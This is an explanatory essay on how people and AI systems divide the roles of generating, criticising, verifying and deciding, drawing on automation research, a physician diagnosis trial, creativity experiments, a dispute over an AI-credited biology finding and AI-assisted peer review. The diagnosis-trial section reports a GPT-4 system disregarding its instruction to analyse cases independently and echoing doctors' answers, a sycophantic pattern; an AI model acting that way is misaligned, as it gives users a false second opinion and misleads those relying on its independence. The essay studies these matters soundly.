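# Dividing Epistemic Roles Between People and AI Systems

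## The four roles and where the question comes from

When a person and an AI system work out an answer together, they have four roles to divide: proposing the answer, looking for faults in it, establishing whether it is right, and making the final decision about what to believe. These roles are called epistemic because they concern knowledge and belief, and the person and the AI can divide them in many ways. A student may ask a chatbot for an essay and correct it, or write the essay and ask the chatbot for corrections. The finished essays might look much alike, but how much the student has learned and how far anyone should trust the essay may differ a good deal.

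Most of these systems are language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. They produce new text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. A language model's false answers can read as smoothly as its true ones, which is a large part of why it matters who checks the answers.

### Generator, critic, verifier, authority

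An epistemic role is a part that someone or something plays in reaching a belief or gaining knowledge. An invented case helps distinguish the four roles. An inspection has found rust on the main beams of an old road bridge, and a council engineer and an AI system must report whether the bridge can stay open to lorries.

The generator produces candidate answers, ideas or drafts. Here it writes a first version of the report, which concludes that the bridge can stay open because each beam can resist a bending moment of 600 kilonewton-metres and the heaviest permitted lorry causes only 500. (A bending moment measures how strongly a load works to bend a beam.) Because the generator's job is to produce a candidate, it can do that job even if the candidate is wrong.

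The critic raises objections and suggestions but doesn't settle whether the work is right. A critic of this draft might point out that the figure of 600 comes from the original drawings, which show the steel before it rusted. This objection is worth raising even if the rust turns out to be harmless.

The verifier checks a result against a standard to establish whether it is right. Here, the standard is that a beam's resistance must exceed the effect of the load. For a beam resting on a support at each end, with a load P at the middle of a span L, the greatest bending moment is PL/4. A load of 200 kilonewtons on a 10-metre span gives 500 kilonewton-metres, leaving aside the beam's own weight and the safety factors that a real assessment would add. If the remaining steel can resist only 450 kilonewton-metres, the draft is wrong.

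The authority is the party whose word settles the matter, but the term covers two different positions. An epistemic authority is a source that is far better placed than oneself to know about a subject, and whose word one has reason to take. Philosophers disagree about whether that word should replace one's own reasons or be added to them. Official authority is the formal power to issue a decision or finding, whether or not its holder knows best. The council's engineer has official authority over the bridge because of her post, but a specialist in corroded steel who has no power to close the road may know far more about the beams.

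In ordinary speech, "review" covers criticism, verification and official approval, and a reviewer can approve something without criticising or verifying it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user), warns that a user may keep reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement. Such a user exercises official authority without verifying the agent's actions.

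### Roles and their holders

None of the four definitions mentions people or machines. A role is distinct from whoever or whatever holds it, and existing classifications of AI agents show why the distinction is needed. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes one scale that grades agents by the AI's role and another that grades them by the user's role, and both use the term "consultant". On the first scale, the consultant is an AI that does substantive work when a person calls on it. On the second, the consultant is the user, while the agent plans and acts over long stretches. The same actor, human or AI, can also receive different levels of authority depending on what the task requires, as in *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026).

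One party can hold several roles, but combining roles makes them less independent. An engineer or AI system working alone holds all four. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines this problem in software, where a single family of models may now write a program, defend it and test it. Suppose, for illustration, that a drafter gets the load calculation wrong in one report out of 20, and that a checker overlooks one wrong calculation out of 20. If the failures are independent, one report in 400 goes out with an undetected error. If the drafter and checker are the same model, and one gap in its training causes both failures, the figure could stay close to one in 20. Verification standards have usually required a different team or supplier to do the check so that it is independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that this no longer guarantees independence once both teams rely on the same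 underlying model.

Several parties can also share one role. In the bridge case, the system and the engineer might verify the result together, with the system recomputing the bending moments and the engineer measuring the steel. But sharing does not always help. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment with a simulated control task in which performance was worse when person and computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone.

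The bridge report could come about in at least three ways.

| Arrangement | Drafts the report | Raises objections | Checks the load calculation | Settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer-first | Engineer | AI system | Engineer | Engineer |
| System-first | AI system | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| Signature-only | AI system | AI system | AI system | AI system in effect; the engineer signs |

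In the engineer-first arrangement, the engineer forms a view before the system contributes anything, then rechecks her own figures in response to its objections. In the system-first arrangement, she starts from the system's finished text, looks for weak points and reworks the calculation herself. In the signature-only arrangement, the system generates the draft, a list of possible objections with answers, and a statement that the calculation holds. The engineer still has official authority, but she relies on that statement when she signs. System-first and signature-only reports differ in whether she did the calculation, but someone at the council could not tell them apart, because both are machine-written text above an engineer's name.

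Three more concepts describe what can happen to her judgement. Deference is believing or doing something because another source says so. The engineer defers to a laboratory when she accepts its figure for the strength of the steel. She would not be deferring if she had followed the test and seen the result herself. Most deference is harmless and nobody could work without it, so the useful question is when a source deserves it.

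Anchoring is the tendency for a person's judgment to be pulled toward the first answer they see. An engineer who reads "600" before she examines the beams may settle on 550, when someone who hadn't seen that number would have said 450. This can happen even if she doesn't trust the source at all, so anchoring is a hazard even for people who intend to judge for themselves.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. It can lead a person to act on a wrong suggestion despite available evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. An engineer who has the rust measurements on her desk but still approves the system's figure of 600 makes the first mistake.

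### Fitts's list and the levels of automation

Engineers and psychologists were dividing work between people and machines long before machines could write. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) advised the American body then planning the future of air-traffic control. In it, ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University drew up what engineers later called the Fitts list. They judged that people were better than the machines of the day at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at five: responding fast and with smooth force, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation),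 and doing many things at once.

Such a list can be used to give each task to whichever party does it better, but the psychologists cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. Their own example supports this caution. To show how flexible people are, they asked the reader to think of all the ways they could have worded the paragraph they had just written, and rewording a paragraph is now one of the easiest tasks for a language model.

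Their advice about monitoring has held up better. People who must watch for long periods while little happens become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep, so Fitts and colleagues proposed that, in general, machines should monitor people. They pointed to the railways, where people kept traffic moving and mainly automatic equipment watched for collisions. In the bridge example, an engineer would write the report and a program would block any report in which the load exceeds the resistance. This was a working principle that research had not yet established. The chairman of the sponsoring committee warned in his foreword that readers might dispute it, and the psychologists themselves asked for studies to test whether people really monitor automatic equipment so badly.

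A list of this kind assigns each task entirely to either people or machines, but later researchers allowed for degrees of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles and proposed a ten-level scale of automation that became the model for most later ones. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished types of automation as well as levels. A designer can automate the gathering of information, its analysis, the decision and the action, each to a different degree. They also stressed that automation changes people's work as well as taking over some of it, which the original list could not show.

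The current scales for AI agents descend from this work. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues (2025) define five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses the scale to grade the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves. The levels record how much control a person keeps, but they are much less informative about how anyone knows the result is right. An approver who reworks the load calculation is on the same level as one who clicks "yes", and Feng and colleagues list how to prevent "meaningless approvals" among their open questions. Asking who holds the verifier's role distinguishes the two approvers.

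### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument about what automation leaves to people comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them by automating every task he can work out how to automate. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

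Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. An operator who has spent years watching a process may be a beginner again when he has to control it, and he will need more skill than usual because something has probably gone wrong. He also lacks the current mental picture of the plant that manual operators build up. Some of them arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which a later generation could not be expected to have.

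Watching is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator has to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes them better than he does. He cannot follow its calculations in real time, so he can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring task impossible. Assigning each task to the party that does it best is therefore not enough, because it ignores how the leftover job affects the person's skill and motivation. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment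 in operator training.

An engineer with a draft report on her screen faces little of the time pressure that Bainbridge's operator did. The operator might have minutes or seconds, while the engineer can spend an afternoon on the beams, and Bainbridge granted that people who are not rushed can be impressive problem solvers. But the loss of skill applies fully, since someone who no longer does load calculations will in time be unable to check one. So does the awkwardness of checking a system that one uses because it is better or faster. Recent writing on AI largely agrees. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Simkute and colleagues (2024) for the claim that generative AI reproduces Bainbridge's ironies as office work shifts from producing content to evaluating it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to agents, claiming that the more capable the system, the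 harder it is for a person to intervene reliably, above all in the rare cases where intervention matters most.

### What generative systems changed

In all of this earlier work, designers fixed the machine's role in advance. An autopilot holds a course, but a pilot can't ask it what is wrong with the flight plan. A language model's role depends on the request. The engineer can ask for a draft report, then for the weakest points in the draft, then for a check of the load calculation, and finally whether the bridge can stay open. Within ten minutes, the same system has acted as generator, critic and verifier, and also as authority if she treats its last answer as settling the matter. Her requests determined these roles, though she may not have noticed.

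Zhai (2026), in *Generative AI User Experience*, names the four roles together when discussing students and teachers who use ChatGPT, giving them as examples without defining them. As part of a theory of three unwritten contracts between user and system, Zhai describes the roles as "dynamically negotiated rather than fixed". Zhai also cautions that a generative system, unlike older classroom tools, can simulate the role of an epistemic authority, which bears on the last of the four. The same caution applies to verification. When the engineer asks for a check of the load calculation, the system may redo it with the measured thickness of the steel, or it may just produce a fluent paragraph stating that the figures are correct, and she cannot tell which from the wording alone.

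## The generator and the effect of going first

When the engineer asks an AI system for a draft report, she has already framed the question, which is a separate job from answering it. If the council asks whether the bridge can stay open to lorries, the answer will be some form of yes or no, but if it asks what weight limit would keep the bridge safe, the answer will be a number of tonnes. The generator supplies particular answers within that framing. The chooser comes next and can pick only from those answers. If the draft weighs keeping the bridge open against closing it, the engineer may choose carefully between the two and never think of restricting lorries to the middle lane.

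Generation can also be divided. An idea and the words that express it can come from different parties, as when the engineer thinks of the lane restriction and the system writes the page recommending it. Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, divide creative writing into ideation, outlining, drafting and editing, and treat ideation and outlining as the more creative half. Several experiments that seem to disagree about AI-generated drafts split these parts differently between people and AI.

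### Why the first version carries weight

A first version puts some candidates in view and leaves others out. It also anchors whoever comes second. A little arithmetic shows when anchoring does harm. Let x be the answer a person would have given alone and a the answer she sees first, and suppose she ends up a fraction w of the way from x to a:

final answer = x + w(a − x)

The engineer in the earlier example would have estimated a beam's resistance at 450 kilonewton-metres, but she read 600 and settled on 550, so w is two-thirds. If the true figure is 450, the anchor caused an error of 100. If the rust is only on the surface and the true figure is 580, the anchor reduced her error from 130 to 30. On this model, moving towards the first answer reduces her error whenever that answer is closer to the truth than her own would have been. Either way, her estimate is less independent, which matters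 if anyone counts her agreement as a second opinion.

Language models can be influenced in a similar way. If the engineer includes her own conclusion in her request, the model predicts its reply partly from that conclusion, and may simply repeat her view in better prose. Whichever party goes first can therefore distort the other's contribution, and a trial with doctors found signs of this in both directions.

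### A diagnosis trial with both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters who gives the first opinion on a patient. The 70 participants were US-licensed physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and 39 were still in specialist training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. For each case, the doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, named a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two physicians marked every answer on a 19-point scale without knowing whose it was.

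The AI system was a version of GPT-4 with long custom instructions. In the AI-first group (27 doctors, 108 cases), doctors pasted in the case and could read the system's analysis before answering. In the AI-second group (43 doctors, 146 cases), doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the system's analysis, and kept or revised their answers. In both groups, the system could also produce a table of agreements and disagreements with a short critique of each diagnosis, so it acted as both generator and critic.

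The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the AI-second group 82%, against 75% for doctors with conventional resources alone. That 75% comes from the answers the AI-second group gave before consulting the system. The AI-second gain of 6.8 percentage points is therefore measured against the same doctors' earlier answers, while the AI-first gain of 9.9 points is measured against a different group of doctors. The AI-second doctors also considered each case twice. Because no group reconsidered its answers without AI, we can't tell from the trial how much of their gain came from the system's advice and how much from reconsidering.

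The system working alone scored 87% on average. The paper's abstract gives its score as 90%, which matches the median of 89.5% reported in the discussion. The researchers calculated the system's score from 30 answers, five for each case. Neither group of doctors did better than the system alone, though the differences were not statistically significant.

Overall, the order made no significant difference. The AI-first group was ahead by 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences compatible with the data) from 1.7 points behind to 7.6 points ahead. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so they could easily have missed a real advantage of 3 or 4 points for either order.

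Order did matter for the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of an answer that a doctor would act on. The AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on these (confidence interval 1.1% to 16%), while the two groups scored almost the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. This result is less certain than the overall comparison because it was one of several secondary outcomes, and the researchers analysed it with a simple t-test on cases, which does not account for the same doctor contributing several cases.

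If the AI-first advantage is real, anchoring could explain it. The system alone outscored the unaided doctors by about 12 points, so being pulled towards its answers would usually have helped. Everett and colleagues suggest that its analysis is more persuasive when doctors see it before completing their own, and cite earlier radiology research that found such an effect. But their trial did not measure anchoring directly. The AI-first group could also use the system from the start to generate ideas and build their answers, so the two groups differed in more than the order of opinions.

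Doctors who answered first were still influenced by the system. Fourteen of the 43 in the AI-second group wrote nothing to it beyond the required case and answers, yet all 14 changed something after reading its analysis. Across the group, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose after doctors consulted the system in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8% of the group's cases. Nearly all the doctors in both groups said seeing the system's recommendations made them more confident in their lists of diagnoses.

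### When the machine comes second

The custom instructions were for the system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the facilitator noticed during the sessions that it did not seem to be doing so. The researchers then sampled 58 cases, 29 from each group, and compared the system's list of diagnoses with the list the doctor had written unaided. The system's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first and in 3% when the system had gone first. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

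In the AI-first sessions the system had no doctor's answer to copy, so the 3% indicates how often its list would happen to cover all three of a doctor's diagnoses. If the system had not been reading the doctor's answers, the figure for the doctor-first sessions should have been about the same. Instead, the counts were 14 out of 29 for doctor-first and one out of 29 for AI-first. The gap is large, but the sample covered only two of the six patient cases, another language model judged which diagnoses matched, and the researchers looked for the effect because they had already seen signs of it. The evidence that the doctor's answers influenced the system is therefore stronger than the evidence for how large the influence was.

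This changes what a doctor can learn from the system's agreement. Suppose she suspects a clot in the lung, lists two alternatives, and finds all three on the system's list. If the system had worked independently, a full match would be rare and would give her some reason for confidence. If it has read her answers, a full match occurs about half the time, and some of those matches merely reflect what she typed, so she may mistake a partial copy of her own opinion for a second one. Everett and colleagues connect the effect with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training on human approval can strengthen.

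An instruction to be independent was evidently not enough. Withholding the doctor's answers is more dependable. She can send the case alone and reveal her answers only after the system has committed to a list. If she also writes her list before reading the system's, neither anchors the other, and their agreement is some evidence that they are right. This takes longer and may reduce accuracy, since the AI-first doctors did at least as well as the others. A hospital might accept anchoring on a strong system if it wants the best answer to one case, but not if it wants two independent opinions.

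### Ghostwriters, sounding boards and questions

Advertisements and stories can be good in many ways, unlike a diagnosis, which is right or wrong. *Large Language Model in Creative Work* (Chen and Chan, 2024), an early experiment on advertising, found that the language model's role mattered a great deal. Experts and non-experts wrote advertising copy with or without a model. Some used it as a ghostwriter that did most of the writing, while others wrote the copy themselves and used it as a sounding board for feedback. The researchers then ran the advertisements on major social media platforms and counted clicks.

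Ghostwriting brought no significant benefit overall and made the experts' advertisements worse. The sounding board improved the non-experts' advertisements and brought their content closer to what experts wrote. Chen and Chan analyzed the texts and concluded that ghostwriting had an anchoring effect that lowered the quality of the advertisements. Their result fits the arithmetic above, since a mediocre draft pulls a professional copywriter away from the better one they would have written alone and does less harm to a novice's work.

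In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) compared a wider range of arrangements. They asked 486 people in the United Kingdom to invent new uses for car features such as cameras, sensors and speakers. One group worked without AI and another chatted freely with GPT-4.1. In the model-led group, the participant typed an idea of at most ten words, and the model rewrote and developed it in one step. The other two groups were human-led. In the suggestion group, the model offered three alternatives and then three ways to develop the chosen idea. In the question group, the model gave facts about car technology and analogies from other fields, and then asked questions that the participant had to answer to develop the idea.

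Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated each idea for originality and usefulness. To measure diversity, the researchers converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated its distance from the average of all the other ideas in its group:

diversity of an idea = 1 − cos(its embedding, average embedding of the others)

A group scores low if its members all come up with similar ideas, however good each idea is. Participants also rated how much the idea felt like their own (from 1 to 7) and how much mental effort the task took (from 0 to 100).

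| Arrangement | Idea quality | Diversity | Felt ownership | Mental effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-led rewrite | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Model asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Model makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Only the model-led and question groups produced significantly better ideas than people working alone. The model-led group's ideas scored highest on average but were also the most alike. Maier and colleagues also compared each person's first idea with the finished one and found that the model's rewriting had made ideas more alike, while its questions had made them more varied. They conclude that the question format preserves both diversity and ownership. This slightly overstates the result for ownership, because people in the question group felt more ownership than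 those in the model-led and free-chat groups, but less on average than people who had no AI.

Twenty conversations from each AI group suggest why the outcomes differed. In the model-led group, 90% of participants accepted the model's version without developing it further. In the question group, 60% elaborated substantially and the other 40% went further by adding something new. One participant began with the idea of using car cameras for video calls. The model mentioned that such cameras can work in low light and infrared, but the participant was still the one who came up with turning the idea into a system for detecting threats to personal security.

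In a second experiment, Maier and colleagues asked 640 people to invent products for university students that would sell for less than £40. The question and model-led groups again produced better ideas than people working unaided, by almost identical margins. The researchers also added a model-led version in which participants chose among the model's proposals in each of several rounds. Its ideas were no less diverse than the question group's, but participants felt far less ownership of them. Repeated choosing seems to have kept the ideas varied without making people feel the ideas were theirs.

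### Where the results conflict

Of the arrangements that Maier and colleagues tested first, having the model do the writing gave the highest average quality. Hosanagar and Ahn found nearly the opposite. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story unaided on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. When using ChatGPT, one group could only accept or reject what the model produced at every stage, including the idea. A second group came up with the idea and outline, then let the model draft and edit. A third group shared every stage with the model. The first group's stories scored about a third of a point lower on a seven-point scale than those of either other group.

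The two studies conflict less when we consider whose idea the model was developing. People in the model-led group of Maier and colleagues supplied the initial idea, even if it was only ten words long. So did the students who gave the model an outline, and they did well. The students who did badly had contributed no idea. Both results are compatible with the view that a model can do most of the writing without lowering quality, as long as a person has decided what the piece is about.

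Expertise accounts for another part of the disagreement. Ghostwriting harmed the expert copywriters, and in the story experiment the accept-or-reject arrangement held back mainly the stronger writers, whose advantage over weaker ones almost disappeared. Maier and colleagues recruited from the general public and did not report results by skill, so the study's averages would not show any similar loss among the most inventive participants. Expertise is the best-supported explanation because two separate experiments found the same pattern.

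The effects of task and model are harder to separate. The stories needed coherence over many paragraphs, which GPT-3.5 was poor at, while the car ideas needed only short descriptions and came from GPT-4.1, a much stronger system. The accept-or-reject stories lost marks mainly for coherence and interest, as expected from a weak model on a long task. But none of these experiments gave the same task to two models, so we can't tell how much of the gap a better model would close. All of them used systems that are now well behind the best available. If AI drafts have improved since then, fewer people will be good enough that anchoring on one makes their work worse, but those who are will still be affected.

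Maier and colleagues also discuss why, contrary to earlier work, suggestions and free chat did not raise quality in their experiments. They point to the complexity of the task, people's inexperience in writing requests, and fixation, the habit of sticking with an idea one has already seen. Unlike a question, which leaves the answer open, a fully worked suggestion leaves little for the reader to add. That fits the conversations they examined, in which 80% of people in the suggestion group added little or nothing of substance.

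Loss of variety is the most consistent drawback of letting the model generate, and the story experiment helps show where it arises. When students supplied the idea and outline, their stories were as varied in genre as unaided ones, but the texts were still more alike than those written without AI. Whoever had the idea largely determined the genre, and the model's drafting made the stories alike in other ways. No one could notice this similarity from a single good story, though a publisher with 200 submissions might.

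Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, also separated ideas from wording. They randomly gave some of their 360 participants access to ChatGPT for a composition of about 150 words and recorded every exchange. Access raised the creativity scores outside readers gave, but only among people who used the system, and the benefit peaked at around eight requests. The researchers then split the effect of asking for an idea into a direct part, from the idea itself, and an indirect part, from the AI-written language people then used. The direct part was negligible, and people who asked for ideas scored higher because they used more of the system's wording.

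This suggests that the model was more useful for writing than for supplying ideas, at least for a short text. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the experiment randomized only access to the model. Participants decided whether to ask for ideas and how much text to keep, and people who made different choices may also have differed in other ways that affected their scores. An experiment that assigned some people an AI idea and others an AI draft would be a better test.

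### Who found the enzyme system?

In all these experiments the researchers knew who had generated what, because they had arranged it. A dispute in biology shows how hard this can be to determine outside an experiment. On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual set of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The set includes a gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a series of repeated DNA sequences. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that became the basis of gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents searched for some 21 hours.

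Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, objected that his team at the University of Copenhagen had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work, but it had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) describes the dispute, including Mestre's concern that Anthropic might have used such information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

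Mestre also said that Anthropic's finding matched his team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). There is also doubt about how much people guided the search, and Anthropic's own accounts differ. Its announcement limited the scientists' part to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. According to the technical report, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, the search ran without human intervention and ended in written reports for human reviewers, after which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited the finding "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude.

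We can compare these statements more easily by separating framing, generating and choosing. Anthropic's scientists framed the question when they wrote the prompt. On the company's account, the agents then generated the candidate, the proposal that this enzyme and these repeats form a system worth studying. People received the agents' reports and directed the follow-up. If that account is right, Claude was the generator, but "autonomously discovered" implies more independence than that, because people started the search and steered the follow-up.

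Two parties can each generate the same idea, whoever has it first. The Copenhagen team may well have had this one first without having supplied it to Claude. Its earlier work counts against calling Claude the generator only if the idea reached the agents through training, the prompt, or something they read during the search, because they would then have retrieved the finding instead of producing it. Other researchers had already identified the enzyme in the candidate, and Anthropic claimed novelty only for the pattern around it.

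Some biologists dispute the word "discovery" for a different reason. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post in which a biologist said that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. Anthropic did not know what it does. This objection is about how much a candidate is worth before anyone knows its function, and it would apply equally if a graduate student had found the pattern.

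Several kinds of evidence could settle who generated the finding. The complete prompt would show whether it pointed the agents towards these viruses, this enzyme or repeated DNA. Logs of all the agents' sessions would show what they read and whether anyone intervened. A record of earlier searches would show whether people had refined the prompt after seeing partial results. The Copenhagen team's dated notebooks and conversations with Claude would establish what the team knew and exactly what it had shared.

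The training data would be the hardest to check, because Anthropic holds it. An outside auditor could search it for the team's DNA sequences or for "jumbotrons", the team's nickname for the enzymes. Researchers could also repeat the agents' database search with a model whose training ended before the team first discussed the repeats with Claude. If that model found the pattern from the same databases and a prompt that gave no hint of it, the agents would not have needed the Copenhagen work. If it failed, the newer model might have succeeded because of a leak in its training data, or the older model might be less capable.

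## The critic and the value of an objection

Suppose the engineer in the bridge example answers the critic's objection about the old drawings by measuring the beams. She finds only surface rust and keeps her conclusion. The objection failed, but it was useful because her conclusion now depends on a measurement instead of an old drawing. A verifier who had declared the draft wrong for the same reason would have made a mistake.

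People rely on a verifier's verdict, so a verifier has to be accurate. They can examine a critic's objection for themselves, so they don't have to rely on the critic in the same way. A trainee who has never assessed a bridge can ask whether anyone has measured the steel, and the question is just as useful as if a professor had asked it. A critic can therefore be less reliable than the author whose work it reviews, as long as it notices what the author missed often enough to justify checking its objections.

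How often is enough depends on the stakes. If p is the probability that an objection is sound, B the benefit of acting on a sound one and c the cost of checking it, an objection is worth checking when

pB > c

If a missed error would cost the engineer 40 hours of rework and each objection takes an hour to check, she should keep checking as long as more than one in 40 is sound. (This rule is cautious, since it doesn't count the benefit of objections that are wrong but still useful.) But checking weak objections can take more time than it saves. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper, with a 10% chance that one of them is a critical error. After ten readings, a person would have about 100 possible problems to check to find one critical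 error. At an hour each, the checking would take 100 hours and save 40 hours of rework.

A critic's silence is also weaker evidence than a verifier's approval. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dycke and Gurevych made 931 altered versions of 133 accepted AI papers. The edits broke a critical link between evidence and claim in 391 versions and were harmless in the other 540. Automated reviewers' comments and scores did not differ significantly between the two sets. A system can evidently produce many sensible comments without detecting that a paper's evidence no longer supports its claims.

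A good critic needs enough independence from the author to notice what the author missed, and its objections must be specific enough for someone to check. It should also have no power to decide, so that a mistaken objection wastes only the time spent answering it. The best place to test these requirements is scientific peer review, in which researchers report on a submitted paper's faults and merits before a committee or editor decides whether to publish it. Three large AI conferences have each given AI a different role in peer review.

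| Conference | What the AI system commented on | Who saw the comments | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Reviewers' reports | The reviewer and the programme chairs | 18,946 reports |
| AAAI-26 | Papers under review | Authors, reviewers and the committee | 22,977 papers |
| ICML 2026 | Papers before submission | Authors only | About 4,500 papers |

### Private criticism for authors

Before the January 2026 deadline of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), authors could send their papers to Google's Paper Assistant Tool. The tool divides a paper into parts, checks each with a language model and returns a combined report, usually within about half an hour. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that 869 authors answered a survey afterwards. Among those whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said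 the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said they had run new experiments because of the feedback.

The tool was far from reliable. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues report that, in a survey for the same programme, 92.1% of respondents would use the tool again, but only 64.8% considered its feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact. At least a quarter of respondents would therefore use it again despite not considering its feedback mostly grounded. Its known faults included claiming that a correct proof was wrong. An author who knows the proof can often dismiss such a claim, and reading it does much less harm than publishing a real error. However, the survey recorded only the opinions of volunteers, was run by the tool's makers and the conference's organisers, and had no comparison group.

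Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticism, against 48.2% for the top-rated human review, even though its criticisms were less often correct. When the AI reviewers were right, the scientists more often rated their points significant and well evidenced.

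Criticism also seems most valuable to people who otherwise get little of it. In the field experiment *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), researchers sent AI feedback to randomly chosen authors who had posted manuscripts online. Across 31,020 manuscripts, the feedback raised the share revised within a month by 12.55% relative to the control group. Among manuscripts written entirely outside English-dominant environments, the relative rise was 19.9%, but the absolute rise was small, at 0.7 percentage points, which implies that the share revised rose from roughly 3.5% to 4.2%. The feedback had no clear effect on authors in English-dominant environments or on those with longer careers.

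### Comments on the reviewers

At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025, an AI system gave reviewers feedback on their reports. After a reviewer submitted a report, the system compared it with the paper and checked for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Its designers did not want it to suggest new objections to the paper. One reviewer had asked only how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. In response to feedback that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, the reviewer replaced this question, which was nearly useless to the authors, with one they could act on, about the method's performance on Llama 3 with a particular dataset.

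Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran this as a randomised trial. They randomly divided the submitted papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reports would receive feedback. This selected 22,467 reports for feedback and left 22,364 as controls. The system commented on 18,946 of the selected reports. It classified most of the others as needing no feedback, and some of its comments failed automatic quality tests.

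Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reports, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The first figure leaves out reports that the system already rated as good, so the comparison is not quite fair. If we count every selected report and assume that nobody revised without feedback, the figure is still 22%. The feedback therefore raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

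Reviewers adopted an estimated 12,222 suggestions, or 17.7% of those the system made. Reports selected for feedback grew by an average of 14 words more than those in the control group. The more widely quoted figure of 80 words applies only to reviewers who chose to revise, who may have been more diligent to begin with. Authors' replies to reviewers were 6% longer in the feedback group, and the reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer.

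Longer text isn't necessarily better, so two AI researchers compared original and revised reports without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised report in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues had drawn these cases from reports whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The result is good evidence that following the advice improved a report, but it doesn't measure the average benefit of sending the advice.

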